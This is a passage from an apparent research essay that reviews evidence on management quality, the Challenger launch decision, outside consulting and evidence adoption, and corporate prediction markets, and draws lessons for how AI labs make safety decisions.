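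Larger firms may have higher management scores because well-managed firms grow more, rather than because management improves as firms grow. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Bloom, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) found that better-managed American firms close and sell more of their factories than other firms, but open and buy even more, so on balance they expand. The link between size and score is also stronger in countries with freer markets, such as Denmark and the United States, than in Pakistan or Russia. That is what we would expect if competition lets well-managed firms take business from the rest.

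Firms also score higher for having formal systems. In the 14-country survey, a firm scores well if it routinely collects and shares performance figures without the plant manager having to do it personally. An owner with twelve workers who sees every fault first-hand may decide well and still score badly. With three hundred workers, the same owner would need a formal system to keep up. So larger firms may score higher partly because they have systems to solve a problem that small firms don't have. The survey also uses multiple-choice forms, which record whether a firm has a system but not how well anyone uses it.

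The score leaves out strategy, innovation, finance, and decisions to open or close parts of the business, which include most of the decisions that people worry about at AI labs. Bloom and colleagues chose basic practices that most likely have a best version, and they treated it as an open question whether a high score helps or harms innovation. A lab with a high score would probably run its safety tests on time and report the results to the right people, but it could still make a terrible decision about how to act on those results.

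The forecasting questions are the closest these surveys come to measuring decision quality. The British survey, which ran in 2017 and 2020, asked firms to predict the growth of their own sales and of the national economy. The average error for sales growth was 17.4 percentage points. Firms at the 90th percentile of management scores had errors about 3.5 points smaller than firms at the 10th, or a fifth of the average. For the national economy, the difference was about 5% of the average error. Larger firms also forecast the national economy better. This is further evidence against the simple claim that size is bad, but it is a weak test of the theory, because a finance department can forecast GDP without relying on honest reports from junior staff.

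These surveys can't establish cause, because skilled employees, for example, may produce both good systems and good forecasts. The World Management Survey also excludes firms with fewer than 50 employees, so it can't show whether anything changes when a firm grows to a few dozen people.

### Credit, blame and loyalty

Close observation can show what managers say to one another when a project is failing, which a questionnaire about targets can't. For *Moral Mazes*, Jackall (1988) interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a large public relations agency, and spent months watching them at work. A former vice-president told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

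Managers owed loyalty to their immediate boss, and often also to a patron higher up who could advance their career. Credit went to superiors, so a middle manager with a good idea couldn't claim it and had to wait for a superior to share the credit. Accepting that share renewed the manager's loyalty. Superiors also left the details to their subordinates. Jackall describes a boss who asks for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem, then keeps replying that the subordinate can do better until the subordinate has worked out every detail of the solution the boss had in mind from the start. The boss then has a plan without having to know exactly what harm it involves.

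The bosses Jackall studied sometimes preferred not to know, whereas the boss in economic theories of yes men wants the truth and rewards agreement by accident. Better reporting won't help a leader who is avoiding what Jackall called guilty knowledge, and such a leader may not welcome an outside evaluator who documents a hazard. But a written report from outside makes it harder for the leader to claim ignorance later.

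Blame had just as little to do with the quality of decisions. After one industrial process failed at a cost of nearly $50 million, the researchers who had made part of it work on an experimental scale blamed the way others had put their ideas into practice, while the engineers said the research had obviously been ill-conceived. Jackall concluded that managers' fates depended on how others interpreted their performance, which might differ from their actual performance. Nobody kept a reliable record of who had decided what, so credit and blame tended to fall on whoever was nearby when the results came in. Such a company can't easily learn which of its managers decide well, and the managers have little reason to worry about results that will arrive after they have moved to another job.

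Loyalty did lead subordinates to tell their bosses some bad news. Managers distrusted a subordinate who held back crucial information and let a blundering boss fail, even if they thought the boss was a fool. The boss's failure might also damage the subordinate's own career.

Jackall's findings show that the incentives in the theoretical models also exist in real companies. They don't show how common such behaviour is, since he studied three organisations and a writer naturally selects the most revealing episodes. They also can't show whether a company's size caused the behaviour, because he had no small firms for comparison.

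### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned in the hours before the launch that cold weather made the seals unsafe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) worked through the records and rejected the conclusion of the official inquiry and the press that NASA managers, under pressure from the schedule and the budget, had knowingly overridden the engineers.

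The seals had been a problem for years. When a shuttle returned with damage, engineers found the cause and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The next shuttle came back safely, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk (Hond, 2025, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She wrote that nobody was playing Russian roulette, but that engineering analysis and the success of later flights had convinced people it was safe to fly, and they made "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

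Small increases in the damage engineers accept can compound into a large one. Suppose they will accept damage up to a fifth worse than the worst a shuttle has already survived. After ten such decisions, the limit is about six times the original. The safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of the first 24 all returning safely.

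The engineers' objection came at the end of this process. Thiokol's Allan McDonald recalled in Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy* that the temperature was forecast to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C). The company and NASA arranged an emergency teleconference for the night before the launch, which gave the engineers a few hours to assemble their data. Seals had suffered damage on a warm flight as well as a cold one, so the data didn't clearly show that temperature was the cause, and the engineers couldn't persuade NASA's managers. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and recommended a launch.

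The burden of proof was decisive. After years of accepting damaged seals, NASA expected the people who wanted to stop the launch to prove that flying was unsafe. If it had instead required proof that flying at that temperature was safe, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground, because the data were too thin to prove either. An AI lab could gradually shift the burden of proof in the same way if it releases a model with a known flaw, sees no harm and accepts the flaw in the next model. This is another reason for a lab to keep to the limits in its safety framework.

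Before Vaughan's book, many social scientists had explained the launch by groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts and dismiss outsiders. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* gives some of the evidence, reporting that NASA was overconfident and that the engineers who objected worked for an outside firm. Groupthink explains the final teleconference fairly well, but it is less convincing for the preceding years, when engineers at both organisations studied the damage and flights continued. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A newcomer without the group's loyalties might break up groupthink, but one who relied on NASA's record of successful flights could easily have reached NASA's conclusion. Thiokol's engineers also had specialist knowledge and a place in the discussion, which is more than most outside groups have at an AI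 lab.

Vaughan chose this decision because it ended in disaster. Every organisation that runs complicated machinery accepts small faults, and most of them never kill anyone. One case can show how a series of reasonable-looking decisions leads to a catastrophe, but not how often that happens, or how the people involved could have told this series from the harmless ones.

### Why known improvements don't spread

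Gibbons and Henderson reviewed the research on why firms fail to take up better practices and sorted the explanations into four problems: perception, inspiration, motivation and implementation.

Managers with a problem of perception don't see that they are behind. Gibbons and Henderson give the example of established firms that made alignment equipment for printing circuits onto chips. These firms concentrated on the individual components of their machines and didn't notice that competitors had learned how the whole system worked. The managers who rated their firms 7 out of 10 regardless of the measured score had the same kind of problem.

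Managers who know their firm is behind may still not know what to do about it, which Gibbons and Henderson call a problem of inspiration. Much useful knowledge is hard to write down, so written instructions are often not enough. Gant, Ichniowski and Shaw compared four steel-finishing plants and found that workers in the more innovative ones talked to one another much more across the shop floor. A rival could copy those plants' equipment and job titles and still not get its workers to talk to one another as much.

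Managers may also know what to do but have too little reason to do it. Firms that face many competitors have slightly higher management scores than firms that face few, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Family control seems to matter more. Scur and colleagues cite research by Lemos and Scur in which firms that chose a family member as their next chief executive ended up with scores almost one standard deviation lower than firms that chose a professional manager. Better systems might have made such a firm more profitable, but they can also require the family to hand authority to outsiders.

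Finally, managers may know they are behind, know what to do and try hard to do it, and still fail. Despite more than 300 books about Toyota, other carmakers had great difficulty copying its production methods for a long time. General Motors struggled with them through the 1980s and 1990s, partly because its workers expected to lose their jobs if productivity rose. Practices also tend to depend on one another. If an improvement needs five changes, and each has an independent 80% chance of taking hold, all five will take hold only about a third of the time.

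Gibbons and Henderson explain such failures mainly by arguing that many good practices rest on promises that can't be written into a contract. Some drug companies did better when they let their scientists work almost like academics, as long as the research was useful for finding new drugs. Managers had to reward good science even when it produced no drug, and scientists had to avoid drifting into whatever interested them most. Each side had to believe the other's promise and understand what it meant. A lab that tells its staff they may delay a release over a safety concern has the same two problems, because employees will wonder whether a delay would hurt their careers and which concerns are serious enough to count.

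Gibbons and Henderson don't estimate how often each problem is the main obstacle, although that greatly affects how much outside groups can do. An evaluator's test results can show a lab's leaders that they are behind, published research can show them what to do, and campaigners or regulators can give them a reason to do it. Outsiders can do much less about implementation, because the promises have to come from the staff's own managers.

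## Field experiments: what happens when outsiders bring advice or evidence

Outsiders can help with implementation if a company lets them stay long enough. In 2008, economists hired an international consulting firm to teach modern management methods to cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. They randomly assigned some firms to get months of help and others to get only a report. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) call the results the first experimental evidence on management in large firms.

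### Consultants in Indian textile factories

The consultants phoned 66 firms with 100 to 1,000 employees and offered free advice. Thirty-four were interested, and 17 agreed to commit their senior managers' time. Firms that refused mostly said they didn't need help or couldn't spare their senior managers for a day a week. Some may also have worried about letting strangers see how they handled their taxes. The 17 firms that agreed were similar to the other 49 in assets and management scores. On average, they had about 270 employees and four levels of reporting.

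The 17 firms owned 28 plants, and the researchers could collect detailed data from 20 of them. They assigned 14 plants, belonging to 11 firms, to the full programme, and six plants, belonging to the other six firms, to a control group. The control firms were not told that they were in a control group. The consultants spent about 15 days diagnosing problems at each of the 20 plants and gave its managers a detailed analysis with recommendations. They then stayed at the 14 treated plants for another four months, again for about 15 days a month, to help carry out the recommendations. In total, they spent an average of 733 hours on each treated plant and 225 on each control plant.

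The consultants taught 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories. These included servicing looms before they broke, storing yarn by type and colour, linking pay to performance and scheduling work by customers' deadlines. The plants often had useful information already but no system for using it. Of the treated plants, 93% recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% checked the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a regular procedure for acting on them. The consultants set up daily meetings to review the figures, sat in for the first few weeks and coached the managers who ran them.

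The treated plants, which received a good report followed by four months of help, went from using 26% of the practices to using 63%, a gain of 37 percentage points. The control plants received only the report and gained 12 points, about a third as much.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a centre for randomised trials, gives the final results. In the first year, defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4% and productivity by 16.6%. The researchers estimated that each treated plant gained about $325,000 a year in profit. They based this on savings in yarn, labour and repairs, because the owners wouldn't show them the accounts.

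At a reduced rate, the programme cost the researchers about $75,000 for each treated plant and $20,000 for each control plant. Bloom and colleagues thought a firm would have had to pay about $250,000 for the same help. Even at that price, a treated plant would have recovered the cost in nine or ten months.

Seventeen firms is a small sample, so the researchers checked how easily chance could have produced their results. They calculated the apparent effect of treatment for each of the 12,376 ways to choose 11 treatment firms from the 17, and fewer than 2% gave an effect on defects as large as the one they observed. The same check couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the fall in yarn stocks. The control plants also had consultants on site taking measurements, so the consultants' attention alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

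### Why the owners had not acted before

Every two months, the consultants worked through a fixed series of questions to find out why each plant still lacked particular practices. At the start, owners had never heard of about 15% of the practices, such as regular meetings to review quality. Mistaken beliefs accounted for slightly over 45% of the missing practices. Many owners knew about preventive maintenance but preferred to run a loom until it broke. Others said they didn't need to record defects because their cloth was as good as their local competitors', although it was very poor by international standards.

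Money wasn't the obstacle to making the changes, which cost less than $3,000 per firm. These firms invested an average of $880,000 each over the two years of the programme.

The consultants could quickly teach the owners what they didn't know, but changing the owners' beliefs took longer. Many were sceptical until the consultants tried preventive maintenance on a few looms and it worked, which fits economic theory's prediction that proof can persuade people when advice alone doesn't. Even after an owner was convinced, months could pass before he or she acted. The owners already worked an average of 68 hours a week, and some put off decisions that would have taken very little time.

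The owners could have hired consultants years earlier, but they didn't know their firms were badly managed. So many salespeople also offered to save them money that they were unlikely to listen to one more. The leaders of an AI lab probably treat most unsolicited advice much the same way.

The programme also changed who made decisions. Once owners had daily figures for output and stock, they worried less about theft and let plant managers decide more about hiring, bonuses and maintenance. A typical owner went from visiting the plant every day to visiting three times a week.

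### What was left after eight years

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a return visit in 2017. All 17 firms let the team back in, although one was closing because its owner had died.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | Before the programme | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

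The treated plants had lost 40% of their gain and the control plants two-thirds of theirs. According to the abstract of the published version (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they adopted. The figures are compatible because the plants had also picked up a few other practices since 2011.

The researchers estimated that the programme's effect, adjusted for each plant's starting point, was 21 percentage points in 2011 and 20 in 2017. The gap between the simple averages in the table shrank more, from 20 points to 14. Either way, a clear difference remained, which was more than the team had expected. Before the visit, they predicted on average that the treated plants would be using 40% of the practices. Two of them had worked for a consulting firm where people generally believed that such changes last about three years.

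The treated firms also ran many more looms per worker than the control firms, and the researchers estimated from this that each worker produced about 35% more.

Some practices lasted much better than others.

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Plants that later dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance | 10 | 0 |
| Daily meetings about efficiency | 19 | 3 |
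| Checking defects every day | 16 | 6 |
| Analysing defect records and planning a response | 14 | 7 |
| Daily meetings about defects | 13 | 7 |
| Displaying standard procedures for quality staff | 11 | 10 |

All 20 plants that began recording defects by type were still doing so, but half of those that had started analysing the records and planning a response had stopped. Deciding how to respond took managers' attention every time, even after measurement had become routine. A lab could similarly keep running a safety test for years after its leaders had stopped discussing the results.

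Plants may have been right to drop some of the practices. Managers said some weren't worth the trouble, and many of those that survived had produced the quickest improvements in quality and stock. But the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for about three-fifths of the practices dropped in the treated plants. Another major cause was that directors had become too busy with other parts of the business.

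The practices spread well within firms. In treated firms, plants that had received no consulting used 47% of the practices by 2017, about the same as the plants where the consultants had worked. This is encouraging because researchers have found wide differences among plants within other companies, although copying may be easier when one family runs every plant. The practices hardly spread between firms, and no control firm reported learning from a treated one.

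Shorter programmes have done worse. Bloom and colleagues cite two studies in which smaller firms received light consulting and then, over the next three years, gradually dropped what they had learned.

### Evidence that cities helped to produce

The Indian owners at first had to trust what the consultants told them. A city that has tested an idea on its own residents has much better evidence, and *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined whether American cities acted on it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public services, opened a North American office in 2015 and helped city departments test nudges, which are small changes in wording or presentation meant to alter what people do. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the city's usual letter and others got a simpler one.

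The study covers 73 of these trials in 30 cities, where conditions were about as good as an outside adviser could expect. The departments had volunteered, helped to design the messages and cleared them with lawyers and other officials. The changes were cheap, and on average they raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from 15% to 17%. Staff received a short, plain report and a presentation. Of those who mentioned the results years later, 15 had recollections that could be checked against the records, and 14 of them were right. Even so, cities went on to use a nudge after only 20 of the 73 trials.

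| Trials | Number | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | 27% |
| No benefit, or a harmful effect | 16 | 25% |
| Benefit small enough to be chance | 24 | 25% |
| Statistically significant benefit | 33 | 30% |
| City had not sent the message before | 52 | 12% |
| City already sent the message | 21 | 67% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt nudges that had failed as nudges that had clearly worked. Adoption rose with effect size, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but that difference could be due to chance. Cities even abandoned two new messages that had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

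Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more. A department that posts a letter about business taxes every year can paste in the better wording, but if the letter was created only for the trial, someone has to find staff and time to send it again. When cities didn't adopt a new message after its trial, they sent nothing rather than going back to a worse version.

DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia, and they checked several other explanations. If printing and postage costs were the reason, the gap should shrink for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send, but it was nearly the same. If some cities were just better run, the gap should disappear when comparing trials within one city, but it didn't. The gap also didn't shrink after they allowed for the type of nudge, the policy area and the seniority of the staff involved.

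Nobody assigned the trials at random to new or existing messages, so departments may have cared more about the messages they already sent. DellaVigna and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because a department would need more enthusiasm to set up a new message. Inertia seems the best explanation, although the study can't prove it.

The evidence did affect adoption once a routine existed. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90% of the nudges with a statistically significant benefit and 45% of the rest. The sample is small, but it suggests that officials could tell good results from bad ones and mostly lacked a convenient way to use the evidence.

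The 118 researchers, government workers and others who forecast the results predicted an overall adoption rate of 32%, which was close. But they expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, and it was 55. Government workers came closer than the rest, but still guessed only 22. People who advise organisations for a living were therefore poor judges of what would prevent their advice from being adopted.

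City staff gave similar reasons when asked what would help them adopt successful nudges. They rated priority from decision-makers highest, above money and extra staff, and rated reminders and stronger evidence lowest. One wrote that if managers don't expect employees to do evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list".

The 27% figure leaves out some indirect influence. After 22% of the trials, city staff said they had used similar wording for another purpose or run their own experiments, more often when the original result had been clear. But if cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, the average gain would have been about three times what they achieved.

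### Brazilian mayors and later trials

A 45-minute talk changed policy in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with the National Confederation of Municipalities at its 2016 convention for mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors who planned to attend and invited them to a session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased tax payments, and handed out a short written summary.

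About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. When the researchers contacted municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over everyone invited, the increase was nearly four points, or roughly one extra municipality for every 26 invitations.

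It is less certain that the research findings themselves persuaded the mayors. Some may not have known that reminder letters existed, and others may just have started to think more about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying, which counts against the second explanation. They accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

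A separate experiment tested how 764 officials, mostly mayors, responded to evidence. The officials estimated how much an early-childhood programme would improve test scores, then saw the result of a real trial and could revise their estimates. On average they moved about a third of the way towards the result. However, 28% didn't move at all and 15% moved in the wrong direction, although some of this may come from rounding.

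The Brazilian result may also fit the pattern found in American cities. In a reanalysis by DellaVigna and colleagues, the session seemed far more persuasive in municipalities that already sent a letter and only had to change its wording. But the estimate is imprecise, and another model fits the data about equally well.

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley and colleagues report a trial of a programme that builds longer relationships between researchers and US congressional staff. They found that it led to legislation that appeared to draw more on research.

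Most of the recent studies measure opinions instead of decisions. Igei, Umetani and colleagues (2026), in *Does Evidence Affect Policy Making?*, found that Japanese local officials with experience of statistical analysis relied more on rigorous evidence. A brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes officials who, after learning the results of a pilot study, overwhelmingly expected the full trial to find no effect. They had taken the evidence seriously, but they also became less interested in running experiments. An evaluator who brings a lab bad news could likewise change its leaders' minds but make them less willing to commission the next test.

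Two trials now under way may show more about what officials actually do. *BRIDGE Trial* (Arinaitwe Makaaru and colleagues, 2026) is testing whether senior Ugandan officials' use of evidence depends on how it is framed and who delivers it. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a trial of structured support in Ethiopia's trade ministries, runs until 2028.

### When organisations take outside advice

In all three main studies, someone with authority had agreed to listen. The Indian owners gave up their managers' time, the city departments asked for the trials, and the mayors chose to attend the session. This consent also had to last. Practices lapsed in India when directors became too busy, and American officials said they most needed their leaders to make adoption a priority. An uninvited critic starts without this consent, and may have made the leaders less willing to give it.

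Long stays by consultants helped where many people had to change their habits, as in the Indian plants. The Brazilian mayors needed only 45 minutes, but they were considering one simple letter. An uninvited critic can't sit in on a lab's meetings for four months, so the critic is like a consultant who leaves after the diagnosis. The critic is even worse off, because the consultants had spent 15 days inside each plant before they wrote anything.

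Advice also did better when it fitted an existing routine. Outside critics can sometimes offer advice that does. For example, a lab that already publishes a safety report with each new model could add one more test to it fairly easily, whereas a new review board would need staff, meeting time and a manager. But most of a lab's routines are private, and even professional advisers badly underestimated how much routines would matter in the American cities.

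Uninvited critics can supply a measurement more easily than anything else, since anyone can test a model that is open to the public. A measurement helped the consultants in India win over sceptical owners. In the American cities, though, the strength of a result made little difference unless the city already had a routine for using it. A critic's measurement is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. An embedded evaluator is better placed, because they have the lab's consent and some knowledge of how it works, and may be able to stay until the finding leads to a change.

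The advice in these studies also served goals the organisations already had. The owners wanted more profit and the mayors wanted more tax revenue. A safety recommendation that would delay a product may conflict with what a lab's leaders want, and none of the three studies tested such advice.

### From factories and city halls to AI labs

The largest gap in this evidence is that every organisation had volunteered. Of the 66 Indian firms, 49 turned down free help that proved very profitable for those that accepted it. The study can't show how the help would have affected the 49, and no experiment here tested pressure or criticism on an organisation that didn't want it.

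The advice was also unusually well established. Factories elsewhere had used the 38 practices for decades, and the consultants could see within weeks whether defects were falling. AI labs have no comparable list of proven ways to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they may never learn whether a particular precaution was necessary. Lack of knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle at the labs, because they employ many people who know the research. If so, telling them about good practice would achieve less than it did for the Indian owners, who gained a lot from it.

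These experiments also didn't measure decision quality directly. Better defect records gave plant managers better information, but nobody scored the choices they made with it. Choosing between two versions of a letter is also far easier than deciding whether to halt a training run.

The amount of help would have to grow with the company. The consultants spent about five hours for every employee at a treated plant. At that rate, a company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would need about 27,000 hours, or roughly fifteen people working full-time for a year. A lab could easily afford that, but it would find it much harder to let those outsiders into its daily meetings while keeping its research secret. Changes of management could then undo part of the work, as they did in India, and a lab that has hired most of its staff in the past two years is likely to have many new managers.

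Labs have some advantages over weaving firms and city halls, since they collect far more data and their staff run experiments all the time. The forecasters in the American study expected companies to adopt the results of their own experiments more often than cities do. DellaVigna and colleagues know of no comprehensive data on this, and suspect that companies also suffer from inertia unless their software switches to the winning version automatically. They cite earlier research on an American car-rental firm that tested a new way of setting prices, which none of its ten sites adopted.

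## Forecasting tools inside companies: accurate and seldom kept

Many companies have treated prediction markets much as the car-rental firm treated its new prices. In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and the price of the bet serves as a forecast. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for the lending company Upstart, lists more than 25 large organisations that had run one, including Microsoft, Intel and Goldman Sachs. Early results were good. A market at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the company's planning tools still suggested it could be on time. Another at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales more accurately than the firm's own process. Yet most companies used their markets only briefly, and Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when its academic partners left.

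### How bets become a probability

Suppose a lab's staff can trade a contract that pays $1 if the lab finishes its safety tests on a new model by 30 June, and nothing otherwise. The contract's average payout in dollars equals the chance of finishing, so a price of 80 cents implies a chance of 80%. An engineer who knows that the tests keep crashing puts the chance at 50%, and so expects to make 30 cents on each contract sold at 80 cents. Each sale pushes the price down, until it reaches 50 cents or somebody with good reasons for optimism starts buying.

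In a small company, the engineer may find nobody to trade with. Some companies therefore use software that always quotes a price, following a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. If staff have bought y contracts on "yes" and n on "no", the price of "yes" is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where b sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. With b = 100, the price starts at 50 cents. Someone who then buys 100 "yes" contracts pays about $62 in total and moves the price to 73 cents, which is worth doing only for a person who thinks the chance is above 62%. However many people trade, the company can lose at most $69 on the question. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making foundation, Hanson described such a subsidy as a way of buying information from the traders. In practice, most companies use play money and offer small prizes.

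A market can also avoid the yes-man problem. The analyst who thought safety tests would take ten weeks reported seven because the boss expected four. In a market that rewards only accuracy, the same analyst does best by betting on ten.

### How accurate the markets were

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. They studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company they called Firm X, which their 2013 working paper had named as Koch Industries. They weren't entirely independent, since Cowgill had helped to start Google's market and Zitzewitz had spent time at both Google and Ford.

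Google let all its employees trade, and 1,465 did so between April 2005 and September 2007. Many questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to forecast weekly vehicle sales. Koch hand-picked 58 people to forecast economic figures, commodity prices and political events.

Only Ford had a professional forecaster to use as a comparison. For Google and Koch, the researchers instead used the judgement of the experts who helped write the questions. At Google, for example, a product manager would divide the possible numbers of Gmail users into five ranges that seemed equally likely, so the midpoint of the third range shows roughly what that manager expected.

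The markets had a lower average squared error than the experts at all three companies, by up to 25% according to the published abstract. The working paper gives slightly different figures for each comparison.

| What staff forecast | Benchmark | Reduction in squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: weekly sales | Official expert forecast | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google: demand for its products | Ranges set by an expert | 27% | 0.00004 |
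| Koch: economic figures, in ranges | Ranges set by an expert | 8% | 0.002 |
| Koch: economic figures, over or under a threshold | Threshold set by an expert | 9% | 0.002 |

Squaring the errors makes the improvement look larger than it was. At Ford, a 26% reduction in squared error means the typical miss was about 14% smaller. The Ford result also rests on only 78 forecasts, for six vehicle lines over 13 weeks. If the market and the expert were equally accurate, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. Chance is a much less likely explanation at Google and Koch, but the experts there may have put less effort into setting ranges than Ford's forecaster put into an official forecast. The markets were probably more accurate than the alternatives, but not by enough for a busy manager to notice.

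After allowing for other biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that Google's prediction markets overpriced contracts on good news for the company by about 10 percentage points, and contracts on projects finishing on time by about 24 points. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. They may have wanted to impress management, but traders also became more optimistic the day after Google's shares rose, which looks more like a change of mood. Experienced engineers at headquarters bet the other way and profited, and the optimistic bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. New recruits were especially optimistic, so a lab that has hired most of its staff in the past two years might wait some time for its market to become reliable about deadlines.

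Ford also ran markets on which new features would appeal to focus groups. In the 15 days that the researchers could study, staff badly overrated features that had only lukewarm support. Ford later said it had decided against offering an in-car vacuum cleaner or a Ford-branded bike carrier because of trading in its features market. This is one of the few decisions that a company has publicly credited to a prediction market, although features markets were the least accurate type in the study. Ford was probably right to drop the two products, because traders tended to overrate new features and even they didn't like these.

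### Google's two markets

Dan Schwarz, who founded the second of Google's two prediction markets, wrote a history of both called *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. He reports that about a fifth of the company's employees bet in the first one, Prophit, in the three years after it opened in April 2005. They competed for $10,000 in prizes each quarter, and their markets covered more than 60% of Google's quarterly goals.

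The prices seem to have influenced Google's leaders at least once. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important project, and staff were betting heavily that it would fail again. One leader told a company meeting of being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then explained that the leaders had looked into the problem and made some hard decisions about which candidates they wanted. They filled the post the next quarter, though after six failures they might have done so anyway.

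Prophit closed because of legal and staffing problems, not because executives disliked its forecasts. Its founders meant it to become a public product, but American gambling law prevented this. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly asked the federal regulator of commodity trading to legalise prediction markets, and Cowgill went to Washington in March 2010 to argue for this. By then, the financial crisis had turned politicians against new kinds of trading. The team struggled to get engineers, most of its members moved on, and the last markets paid out in mid-2011. Cowgill wrote in 2012 that the team should have treated the internal version as a product in its own right.

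Schwarz wanted to build that product, and found a use for it at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. Its engineers disagreed about which projects would prevent the most collisions, and its safety data were scattered among divisions with different access rules. Schwarz built a prototype in which engineers forecast the safety measures, and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice-president said the forecasts would help communicate these measures across divisions, but objected that his division was trying to restrict that information. He had some reason to object, because Waymo had recently sued Uber, alleging that a former engineer had stolen its trade secrets. An AI lab that confines sensitive research to small teams would face the same conflict, because a market can use many people's knowledge only if many people can see what it is about.

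Schwarz returned to Google and opened the second market, Gleangen, to all staff in April 2020, a month after the pandemic sent them home. By late 2022, about 15,000 people, or 8% of the workforce, had placed a bet. Schwarz wrote more than a thousand questions on Google's core businesses and once spent a weekend hanging flyers in office bathrooms. Company policy allowed employees to spend a day a week on their own projects, but none of Schwarz's three managers in this period approved that time.

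Some managers at Google forecast how many computers and how much power and land its data centres would need. Errors in these forecasts could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the managers accepted that Gleangen would reduce them, but accuracy wasn't their top priority. Hundreds of people produced or used the forecasts, and the managers had incentives to make the process transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems. The process also helped to settle which parts of Google got scarce computing resources, which gave people a reason to try to influence it. A market might have upset those allocations, and the managers would have gained little from the extra accuracy.

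In 2022, Schwarz and the leaders of Google's main language-model teams launched a forecasting contest. Staff predicted, for example, whether Google would build a language model into Gmail by the following spring and how many parameters its next model would have. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It surprised Google's top executives much more than the employees who worked on language models, so those employees had knowledge that hadn't reached the executives, which a prediction market is supposed to reveal. But the contest's questions were about Google's own models and products, while the executives wanted to know what OpenAI and Microsoft would do next.

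Schwarz concluded that a company must solve difficult operational and political problems before it can use forecasts of its own progress, but that forecasts of its competitors' progress raise almost none of these problems. Executives may indeed be more willing to read forecasts about competitors, but staff might have less to tell them on that subject. At Koch, where the questions were about the outside world, the accuracy gains were only about a third as large as those at Google and Ford, although the benchmarks differed.

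Gleangen did survive, becoming a staffed part of Google's behavioural economics team. Schwarz still called it the company's current market in a 2026 essay for Asterisk, *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*. Companies can evidently keep a prediction market going for years, but getting their leaders to use it is harder.

### Why companies drop them

Hanson's explanation is that managers often don't want to know. In *Prediction Market Quotes*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he repeats remarks that a promoter of prediction markets heard from people who turned them down. A bank's chief executive called a system for forecasting risks remarkable, but refused to use it because only the chief executive and direct subordinates told the board about "unexploded bombs". An official who advised a head of state said that an experiment had succeeded but would not continue, because it interfered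 with the government's ability to shape its story. These quotations are anonymous and second-hand, and the promoter had a reason to remember the most cynical refusals.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz offer firmer support. They knew of four companies where senior managers had asked for a market to be closed or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a famous debacle. But the managers may have already known about the problems and wanted to protect morale. Listed companies also face a legal difficulty, because a price that predicts the failure of an important project may be inside information. Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue for this reason, and Anthropic would face the same difficulty once it sells shares to the public.

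Managers who reject accurate forecasts still put up with some other sources of bad news. Hanson argues in *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, that bosses find it hard to suppress standard warnings such as cost accounts, because everyone would notice. By this reasoning, a prediction market is easy to refuse mainly because few companies have one.

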